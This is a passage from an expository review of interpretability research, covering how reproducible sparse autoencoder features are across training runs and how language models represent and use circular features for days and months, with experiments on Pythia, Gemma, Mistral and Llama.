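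The identifiable SAE (iSAE) makes two changes to a TopK SAE. It keeps the k encoder outputs with the largest absolute values (AbsTopK), so one atom can represent both ends of a two-sided feature, and it adds R(S) as a penalty. A second version, iSAE-ME, also computes the code in five steps instead of one, and each step can use the latents chosen so far to correct the next choice. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M, with activations scaled to length 1.

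| Type of SAE | Squared error | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Allowing negative strengths was the simplest change and gave the largest gain, raising the overlap from about 23 shared latents to about 31. The penalty, which is the part the theory motivates, improved the measured condition of the dictionary but lowered agreement. It did help when a slower search method, orthogonal matching pursuit, computed the codes from the learned dictionaries. In DINOv2, an image model, it also raised the overlap for the ordinary encoder from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder reconstructed Pythia's activations best, but its runs agreed least on which latents were active, although the strengths in its codes differed less between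 runs than those of the TopK SAE.

On artificial data, by contrast, the full set of changes removed the instability almost completely. Nelson and colleagues generated activations from 4,096 random directions with a few dozen active at a time. The TopK runs matched at 0.61 with an overlap of 0.11, while the iSAE-ME runs matched at 0.999 with an overlap of 0.997. The test somewhat exaggerates the weakness of TopK, because the artificial features had both negative and positive strengths, and a TopK SAE of that size has too few atoms to represent both. It still shows that a bad training method can make a well-defined dictionary look unstable.

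The defence therefore holds when the data are built from a true dictionary, but the same repairs fall well short on a language model. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap is mainly a failure of optimization, though they allow that the SAEs may be too small. The same result would also be expected if no finite list of directions generated Pythia's activations. Better optimization could distinguish these explanations, but the five-step encoder shows that lower error alone does not bring agreement.

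### More data and longer training

More training data might make the features reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. They compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which compares encoder weights as well as atoms.

For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million training tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction hardly changed over this range. The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens were already very close to the reference in how well the language model predicted the next token from reconstructed activations.

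Many latents had a recognizable counterpart long before they had a strict match. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but the average similarity between matched atoms was only 0.45. Partners with such low similarity may not represent the same concept. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical terms and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

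More data clearly brings a run closer to the reference, but this doesn't show that independent runs get closer to each other. Ghosh and colleagues compared every SAE with one reference run, and they may have started each SAE from the same weights as the reference. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which is unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents. If the runs did share their starting weights, the match rates probably overstate the agreement between different seeds. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs on smaller and larger samples converge to the same features as data grows. But they assume that all optimal SAEs have the same features, so the theorem can't be evidence that they do.

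Longer training has a similar effect. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the atoms from different seeds were no more alike than random directions. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Someone who used reconstruction to decide when to end training would have stopped too early and concluded that the features were arbitrary.

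Longer training made the features more reproducible, but the improvement levelled off well short of a match. Even after a fiftyfold extension of training, the atoms in this small model were on average about 43 degrees from their nearest neighbours in the other run. On Pythia-410M, Liu's SAEs of different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. Random directions are much less similar in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions, so a higher multiple there doesn't imply a closer match. If the nearest of a few thousand random directions has a similarity of about 0.11, these multiples correspond to an average similarity of roughly 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Gerasimov's group also found some unstable latents that more training did not remove.

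Liu also found that agreement between runs can rise without the runs having learned the same structure. Resampling, a common remedy for dead latents, resets them during training, often towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. With resampling, the similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without it. The jump probably occurred because the resets pushed both runs towards the same inputs. If similarity had been measured only at epoch 10, the dictionaries would have looked almost reproducible.

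### Restricting the possible dictionaries

Researchers can also make different runs agree more by allowing fewer solutions. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and others developed for vision models, require every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, so each atom is a weighted average of real activations. If the data were only the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), then (1, 1) would be a permitted atom and (3, 3) would not. According to Nelson and colleagues, this restriction makes atoms more similar between runs, but Song and colleagues warn that it may make the dictionary less able to represent the activations.

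Ordering the latents should also limit how freely training can rotate them. If two atoms span a plane and only their joint reconstruction counts, training may be free to rotate them within it. If the first atom must also reconstruct the activations as well as it can alone, most rotations increase the loss. Matryoshka SAEs impose a coarse order, since their inner dictionaries must work without the outer ones. In Song and colleagues' comparison, they nevertheless agreed less than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, at 0.63 against 0.77 on Pythia and 0.58 against 0.74 on Gemma. Their order applies only between groups, so training may still be free to rotate latents within a group of thousands, and a stricter order might improve agreement.

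A more drastic option is to change the language model itself. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a model around a fixed SAE, so that its activations become sparse combinations of the SAE's atoms while its performance stays largely intact. A related method fine-tunes the model and the SAE together and pushes the atoms towards right angles with each other, which makes the codes unique and easier to recover. These methods could be a good way to build models that people can inspect, but the resulting dictionary is canonical, if at all, for the new model. It would apply to the original model only if the fine-tuning had hardly changed how the model computes, and similar performance doesn't show that.

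### Principal components are reproducible too

Perfect agreement between runs would not show that a method had found the model's basic concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) already achieves such agreement, but nobody takes its axes for those concepts. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. As long as no two of these directions have equal variance, it returns the same axes every time, up to sign.

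Suppose "plural" has the direction (1, 0) and "French" has the direction (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away, and their strengths vary independently and by the same amount. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, is (0.87, 0.5), halfway between the two features. The second is (−0.5, 0.87), which mostly measures whether French is stronger than plural. Every run of principal component analysis on enough data gives these two axes, but neither is one of the features that generated the activations. The method chooses them because it requires axes at right angles, which the model's features never had to be.

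PCA's axes are stable, but they have not been good units in practice either. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at steering models and detecting concepts, although it beat SAEs in some tests of where a model stores information.

One could reply that agreement between runs means more for SAEs than for PCA, because PCA has a unique answer for almost any data, including noise, whereas SAE training starts from random weights and can reach many different solutions. Gerasimov's group found hardly any stable latents in an untrained model, so agreement between SAEs carries information about the trained model. But runs can share a bias towards compounds such as "blue square", so a latent shared across runs need not be a single feature.

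Nelson and colleagues' own benchmarks also show a gain in reproducibility without a gain in precision. On Pythia, AbsTopK gave the most reproducible dictionaries but scored lowest on a test of whether deleting latents for one concept leaves other concepts alone, at 0.031 against 0.043 for ordinary TopK. The difference is small, and the test may favor TopK because a zero in TopK clearly means the feature is absent.

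A method's dictionary must be reproducible to count as canonical, but reproducibility alone is not enough. Song and colleagues also treat it as a prerequisite, to settle before completeness and atomicity. If a dictionary fails to reproduce, that is stronger evidence against the dictionary than against the model having canonical units, since the method might have missed them.

### From a convention to a discovery

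A dictionary that depends on one training objective is a convention, even if its training runs agree exactly. Agreement between objectives with different biases would be better evidence. If a TopK SAE, an L1 SAE and a method that uses statistical independence instead of sparsity all returned the same atom, no single penalty could explain the match. Song and colleagues' scores only compare SAEs of the same type, so they don't test this. The atom should also reappear when k, the dictionary size or the training text changes. Nelson and colleagues caution that their guarantee may not hold for text unlike the training data.

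Agreement of this kind would not show whether the model uses the atom. Barez and colleagues suggest three tests. Deleting the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and its effects should be limited to that concept. These tests are much more informative when a rival dictionary is tested too, because deleting a principal component may also change the model's behaviour. The evidence favours a set of atoms only if they predict the effects of new interventions better than other atoms that reconstruct the activations equally well.

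When atoms share a subspace, a researcher can easily construct rivals to test against them. For latents that span a plane, the researcher rotates their atoms within it, adjusts the codes so that the reconstruction stays the same, and repeats the interventions. If the original atoms have clean, separate effects and the rotated ones have mixtures of those effects, the original axes are special to the model. If every rotation works equally well, the plane may be a unit of the model, but the choice of axes within it is a convention.

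## Are days and months represented as circles rather than single directions?

The days of the week are the best-known candidate for a two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. They argue that the circle is a single feature and that neither axis of its plane is a feature by itself. If they are right, a list of single directions can reconstruct the activations but cannot be a list of the model's indivisible units.

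### When a feature needs two dimensions

A plane might hold two ordinary features, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that can't be split into smaller ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that make it either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might. It is a mixture if one part stays at a fixed value on some of the inputs, so that those inputs fit in fewer dimensions. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

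If a model represented each day of the week with its own perpendicular direction, the Monday axis would read zero on the other six days, or 86% of the time if all days are equally common. Monday could then easily be split off from the other days, so the feature would be a mixture. If the seven days were instead spaced equally around a circle, no straight line would pass through more than two of them, so no axis would read zero on more than two days. The axes wouldn't be independent either, because however they are rotated, knowing a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

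Real activations are noisy and never meet these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how separable and how mixture-like a feature is. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across 1,000 rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits of information one coordinate provides about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a straight line. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. The mixture index is 2/7, or 29%, for seven exact points on a circle and about 22% for a ring with points all the way round. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

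However, the formula for a mixture, read strictly, would cover seven exact points, one for each day, because a line through two of the days misses the other five. Engels and colleagues concede that their indices measure a matter of degree, while the definition requires a yes or no. Both indices are also purely statistical and do not depend on how the model uses the feature.

### Circles among the atoms of a dictionary

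Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features without knowing them in advance. A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing each day with two axes at once, so they expected a large dictionary to contain several similar atoms in the same plane instead. They therefore grouped atoms by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from each group's latents alone, and examined the principal components of the result.

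The GPT-2 dictionary's atoms at layer 7, about 25,000 in total, were sorted into 1,000 clusters. Manual inspection of roughly 500 clusters picked out three, for days, months and years of the twentieth century. Ranked among all the clusters by a score that combines the two indices, these came 9th, 28th and 15th. The score therefore agrees fairly well with the manual selection, but the result for months is less secure than the one for days. Under another way of combining the indices, months fell to 105th while days rose to 8th.

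In Mistral 7B, the 65,536 dictionary atoms at layer 8 formed about 2,700 clusters. Days and months again appeared as circles, with "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday. The roughly 2,000 clusters inspected contained no other clear case.

These circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the feature is present, so the whole shape is closer to a cone, with distance from the tip giving the strength and the angle giving the day.

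### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether the circles seen in plots affect a model's output, Engels and colleagues asked models to do calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered every starting day plus one to seven days, and every starting month plus one to twelve months.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
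|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but does no better than guessing on the calculation task, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. The other two models could do the task, at least for months, and the interventions used only those two.

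The correct answer to the Monday prompt is Wednesday. Engels and colleagues took the activation at the word "Monday" and fitted a linear map from its five main components to positions on a circle. They then replaced Monday's position with Thursday's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the plane represents the starting day, the answer should move from Wednesday towards Saturday. They ran this test on 294 combinations of prompt and replacement day, and on 1,584 combinations of prompt and replacement month.

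In the early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a Thursday prompt. Moving the point usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect was clearest for days and faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so later changes to the original token have little effect on the answer.

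The plane from the SAE clusters also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 logits higher than the old one (logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities), compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32 logits, but the fitted plane had almost no effect. The unsupervised dictionary had apparently found a plane that has the same meaning across several layers. When they moved the point inside and outside the circle, the answer changed with the point's angle.

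This is good evidence that the plane carries enough information about the starting day for the models to do the task. It doesn't show that an undisturbed model relies on the plane alone, because the intervention erased any information in the other dimensions. It also doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating the point two sevenths of a circle.

The days form seven clumps with gaps between them, so Engels and colleagues also looked for positions between the days. At layer 30 of Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects, as expected if the angle represented time continuously. However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026, *Spokes, not a Ring*) later measured shifts of at most 6.3 degrees for clock times in Llama 3.1 8B, and similar shifts for phrases like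 "very rainy", which don't specify a time.

### Why word statistics produce a circle

Language models learn months from text, so the circle probably starts there. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to how often pairs of words appear near each other. For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together and P_i and P_j their separate frequencies. They study the matrix with entries

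M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

An entry is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and positive if more often. Simple word embedding models such as word2vec approximately learn this matrix's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales it by a constant, its eigenvalue. Each main axis of the embeddings is one of these lists, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

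Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March are related exactly as July and September are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes Wikipedia well. Every row of the 12 × 12 matrix for the months is then the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. For a made-up example, let the entry be 64 for a month with itself and halve with each month of separation, down to 1 at six months. The row for January is

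64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32.

Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month i the value cos(30°·i). Write c(d) for the entry at an interval of d months. Multiplying the matrix by this list gives, for month i,

Σ c(d) · cos(30°·(i + d)) = cos(30°·i) · Σ c(d) · cos(30°·d),

where both sums run over all twelve intervals. The sine terms from expanding the left side cancel, because an interval forwards counts the same as one backwards. The result is the original list multiplied by a constant, so the cosine is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is the last sum, about 127 in the example. The list sin(30°·i) works in the same way and has the same eigenvalue. Plotting the cosine against the sine puts month i at (cos 30°·i, sin 30°·i), and the twelve months form a circle.

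The other eigenvectors are a constant list, which subtracting the average month removes, and waves that complete more than one cycle per year. In the example, the two waves with two cycles per year each have an eigenvalue of 63, and faster waves have 39 or less. The yearly pair therefore comes first, and a plot of the first two principal components shows the circle.

Because the yearly sine and cosine share one eigenvalue, every rotation of them does too. For any angle φ,

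cos φ · cos(30°·i) + sin φ · sin(30°·i) = cos(30°·i − φ),

which is the same wave with its peak in a different place. An axis from January to July and one from April to October describe the plane as well as an axis from February to August and one from May to November. Principal component analysis cannot choose between them, because the variances are equal. The correlations between months determine the plane and leave its axes arbitrary.

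Real text breaks the symmetry slightly, so a principal component analysis of real embeddings will return a particular pair of axes, but their orientation would depend on small irregularities in the text. Sparsity could still favour particular directions, since the twelve month names occupy only twelve points on the circle. But a dictionary with one atom for each point would have twelve overlapping atoms in the plane instead of two perpendicular ones.

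### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle of months does not come only from how months co-occur with one another. Karkada and colleagues built a co-occurrence matrix for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, then set every entry for a pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur only as often as chance predicts. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings made from the edited matrix, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between those embeddings even came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

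The rest of the vocabulary supplies the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the order of the months can be inferred from their relations to such words. Karkada and colleagues recovered the circle using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. Number words, which have no season, did not work. They explain this mathematically by treating the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words at once. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the damage from deleting 144 entries stays constant.

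This test changed a table of word statistics, and nobody retrained a language model on text without those sentences. The predicted shapes closely match the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which links the theory to language models. Unlike a fixed word embedding, a language model can use context to distinguish the month "May" from the verb. The theory gives a good reason to expect the same plane in different models trained on ordinary text, so finding it in two models is weak evidence about whether either uses it, as GPT-2's arithmetic already suggested.

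### Can twelve separate features form a circle?

A circle can also appear when each month is a separate feature by construction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress 10,000 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular word occurs in a passage of Wikipedia, into 1,000 dimensions. The month directions formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to December.

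Here, overlap between features helps the reconstruction, whereas earlier work on superposition mostly treated it as noise that a ReLU has to remove. "Christmas" is more likely in a passage that mentions December, so a December direction that points partly towards Christmas tends to improve the reconstruction. In a smaller experiment with twelve features in a cycle of correlations, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in perpendicular directions when it had twelve.

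This weakens the inference from a circular plot to a single two-dimensional feature. The plot could instead show twelve one-dimensional features whose directions overlap. It rules out twelve nearly perpendicular features in that plane, since neighbouring months on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Under the usual account of superposition, which Engels and colleagues set out to revise, feature directions are assumed to be nearly perpendicular.

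The two readings differ in what should happen when two values are present at once. Separate features can be added together, but on a circle of seven days, adding the vectors for Monday and Wednesday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long as the vector for a single day. A model that stored days only in this plane could hold just one day at a time, which fits a single feature with seven values better than seven independent features. If the model uses more dimensions for the days, it can distinguish the sum from Tuesday, which strengthens the case for separate features.

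### Curves that leave the plane

Such extra dimensions do seem to exist. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions and found that the loops weave up and down through the third, which a plot of two components hides. They found similar bent loops for colours and dates in an OpenAI text embedding model. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century look circular in two dimensions but form an open curve. Positions along that curve have a rank correlation above 0.99 with the order of the years.

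In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the waves with two or more cycles per year explain the bending and make up a large part of the shape. In the example with entries that halve, the yearly pair accounts for only 44% of the variation between months, and the twice-yearly pair adds another 22%. For years, the theory predicts an open curve because they run from a start to an end instead of repeating like months. In Wikipedia embeddings, this curve has kinks at the two World Wars because so many articles concern the same few years that the symmetry breaks.

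Bending the circle also makes more information available to the next layer. A linear readout from a flat circle gives March and September the same total as June and December, because the months in each pair lie on opposite sides of the centre, so it cannot be high for both March and September and low for both June and December. Adding a wave with two cycles per year makes such a readout possible and bends the circle out of its plane. Modell and colleagues make the general point with polynomials, which a linear map can compute from a curve only if the curve occupies enough dimensions.

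Their main result concerns distance. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as dates separated by a number of days, and represent each value by a vector of length 1. They assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance s, as g(s²) for some smooth function g that decreases from 1 at zero. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small step

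‖v − v′‖² ≈ −2g′(0) · s².

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step in the concept. Adding up the steps shows that the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the distance it covers in the concept. The curve may bend in complicated ways, but we can still find how far apart two dates are by measuring along it. The straight-line distance can be misleading when the dates are further apart.

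The subspace for months has no clear boundary, because it contains a strong pair of dimensions, a weaker pair and several still weaker ones. This makes a canonical subspace harder to identify, since claiming that the model has a "month plane" requires a rule for which dimensions to count.

### A sphere for the night sky

Some concepts need a surface instead of a curve. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 stars, constellations and other objects in prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere with a linear regression on eight principal components of the activations, holding that object out of the fit. In six of the seven models, predictions from the best layers explained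 up to 65–85% of the variance in position and had a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. These models therefore contain a map of the sky, though a coarse one, since the typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

The activations showed no sign of the jump in longitude between opposite edges of a flat star chart. This is evidence against a flat chart, which could otherwise have explained the result because its coordinates correlate with those of a sphere. If objects are spread evenly over a sphere, all three axes have the same variance, so correlations don't single out a particular set of axes, just as they don't for the months.

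However, the sphere depends heavily on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the kinds of prompts that performed best, and the sphere almost vanished from the leading components in prompts about an object's age or discoverer. It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. The exception among the seven models, gpt-oss-120b, placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions when asked directly for coordinates, so it must store those positions in some other form.

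### One-dimensional is not the same as linear

Engels and colleagues first circulated their paper under the title "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Anthropic interpretability researcher Chris Olah responded in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their work had helped his group see a confusion in its earlier writing. The group's definition of a linear representation had conflated the claim that every feature has a single direction with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah considered the second claim deeper.

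A circle can meet both requirements. If Monday is at (1, 0) in the plane for days and a third, perpendicular direction represents "French", a token with Monday at strength 2 and French at strength 1 has the activation (2, 0, 1). Within the plane, making Monday stronger moves the point outwards along the same ray, and changing the day moves it to a different ray. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so a probe for Monday or a push towards Monday works as it would for a one-dimensional feature. But Olah noted that no ray is privileged, and treating every ray as a feature would give an infinite list. He thought continuity would favour treating the circle as a single feature rather than a collection, for instance if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday.

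Engels and colleagues accepted the distinction and changed the title. They call the circles linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension. Under their revised superposition hypothesis, a representation is still a sum of sparse, nearly perpendicular parts, but each part can have several dimensions.

The circles therefore count against the claim that every indivisible unit is a single direction nearly perpendicular to the rest. They are still consistent with activations being sums of features. They also don't show that one-dimensional atoms reconstruct activations badly, because any point in a plane is a weighted sum of two directions. A defender of one-dimensional atoms can also list seven overlapping day directions, but that list would leave out the order of the days, which the arithmetic depends on.

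The more common such features are, the more of a canonical dictionary they undermine. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 clusters in two models and found five clear cases, all about the calendar. They don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features nobody has managed to interpret, whether most such features need more than two dimensions, or whether such features are rare. Five clusters cannot explain why nearly half the latents in one Pythia dictionary fail to reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed.

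## Does the model compute with these circles, and are they continuous?

GPT-2's failure at calendar arithmetic suggests that a model can arrange the months in a circle without using the circle for anything. Whether the circle is a unit of the model's computation depends on what later layers do with it, which a plot of activations can't show.

### From shape to use

Interventions are more informative than plots, but different interventions test different things. Adding noise to a subspace shows whether the model's performance depends on the information in it. In *shape happens*, a study of how language models represent dates and times, noise in the subspace of such a shape cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise in random subspaces changed it by at most half a percentage point. The model clearly relies on the subspace, but the result would be the same if later layers treated each date as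 a separate label and made no use of how the dates are arranged.

Replacing part of one prompt's activation with the same part from another prompt is more specific. It can show which variable a subspace holds and where the model combines that variable with others. One can test whether the model uses the circular arrangement by moving an activation along the circle, including into the gaps between months, or by checking whether the model's weights rotate the circle. A model would be using the arrangement if it found the month six months after August by rotating half a turn, but not if it converted August to the number 8, which requires only that the twelve months have distinguishable points.

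### Llama adds months as if they were numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B converts months to numbers. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace that holds one variable, such as the starting month. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October", with activations h₁ and h₂ at the same layer and token. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The patched activation is

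h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁).

It equals h₁ except inside the subspace spanned by R, where it equals h₂. If the subspace holds the starting month, the model should answer as if the first prompt had said "two months after October", which gives December. The search adjusts R, but not the model, to make this happen as often as possible. The success rate is then measured on held-out pairs of prompts.

Feucht and colleagues ran this search on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain sums such as "6+8=". The number to be added reaches the last token of the prompt at layer 15. In the calendar and clock questions, they could swap either the starting value or the number to be added with over 95% accuracy just before the feedforward part of layer 18. Just after it, accuracy for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could swap the answer instead. The model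 seems to combine the two inputs in that feedforward step. Plain sums showed a similar pattern at the same layer.

Because the search is optimised to change the answer, it could find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Patching between tasks is better evidence because the search wasn't trained on it. When Feucht and colleagues patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February", and such patches worked about as often as Llama answers these questions correctly on its own. Patching from months into plain sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. The patches also preserved the difference between 9 and 21, although both stand for September. That difference would have been lost if the model had already rotated around a circle of twelve.

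Llama's mistakes also fit this account. With Monday and January counted as 1, Llama does much worse when the sum passes the end of the cycle. On a circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January, because both are the same rotation.

| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 88% | 25% |
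| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

When Llama got a months question wrong, patching from it into a plain sum still produced the right total 63% of the time. For example, Llama may correctly compute 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to convert it to June.

The circle is present before and after the addition, but apparently not during it. Feucht and colleagues found it in every layer at the word for the starting month or day. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer itself appears at layer 18. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, in which moving "Monday" around the circle changed the answer. The move changes which day the model later converts to a number, which would change the answer even if the model never adds two days by rotating around the circle.

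### The addition has circles of its own

Llama represents the sum on several other circles. A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360° · n/T. On a circle with period 10, the number 14 is at 144 degrees, and on one with period 5 it is at 288 degrees. With period 2, all even numbers are at 0 degrees and all odd numbers at 180. These three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also needs longer periods. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, but did not find periods of 7, 12 or 24.

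All of these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This may be why patching sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums never get that high.

To test whether the model uses these circles, researchers trained linear probes to find them, using only plain sums, and then used the probes to change the sum in calendar questions. Changing the sum from 7 to 6, for example, should change the answer from July to June, and such changes mostly worked. However, the circles had to be enlarged tenfold, which suggests that they don't fully determine the answer.

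Most of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feedforward part of layer 18. Deleting them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons there cut it only to 86%. The 28 include all the neurons important for months and weekdays. Each neuron writes to the plane of one period. One with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". Two others handle odd and even sums, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

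This is evidence against the calendar circle as the unit for addition, but it doesn't support the idea that every unit is a single direction. Each of these circles needs a plane, except the one with period 2, which needs only one axis for whole numbers. The 28 neurons aren't obviously the units either, because several of them have to add up to give the right position in a plane.

The results cover only forward addition in one model, which may answer questions such as "what month is four months before July?" differently. Feucht and colleagues also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, so a circle of twelve could still have a role in that step.

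### A smooth path near the output

Other evidence suggests the shape of the circle does matter for the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B similar questions and took its activations at layer 28, near the end of the model. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the points in calendar order.

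They then replaced the model's activation with points along this curve and, for comparison, with points along a straight line between the same two days. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

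To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and calculated how far the outputs deviated from it during steering. For weekdays, the deviation was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 along straight lines. For months it was 0.36 against 1.09, and there were similar differences for letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays.

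This is good evidence that steering works better along the curve than along a straight line. It is weaker evidence that the curve is continuous in any meaningful sense, because the order of the answers is partly built in. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should give those answers on the way from Monday to Thursday. *Manifold steering*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes the outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle with a path fitted through them, so the stretches between the clusters come from the fitting.

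*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, also steers with points on a fitted curve that lie between the concept's values. It checks whether the resulting text always expresses a valid value and whether all the values appear. For days of the week, seven separate states with sharp borders could pass both checks, because every point on the curve would still produce some day. To find out whether the points between days mean anything, we need a test that can distinguish "partway between Monday and Tuesday" from either day.

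### Seven spokes instead of a ring

Gupta and colleagues designed such tests and concluded that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They fitted the same kind of curve but steered at the weekday itself, in layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation around the curve at a constant speed, the output at the end of the sentence hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days.

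Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as in the earlier study. The choice of sentences doesn't explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues also got steps when they steered the weekday at layer 2 on the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. They attribute the difference to how many layers follow the intervention. Near the output, a gradual change in the activation changes the probabilities fairly directly. After an early intervention, the remaining layers can suppress small departures from a day and amplify the move from one day to the next.

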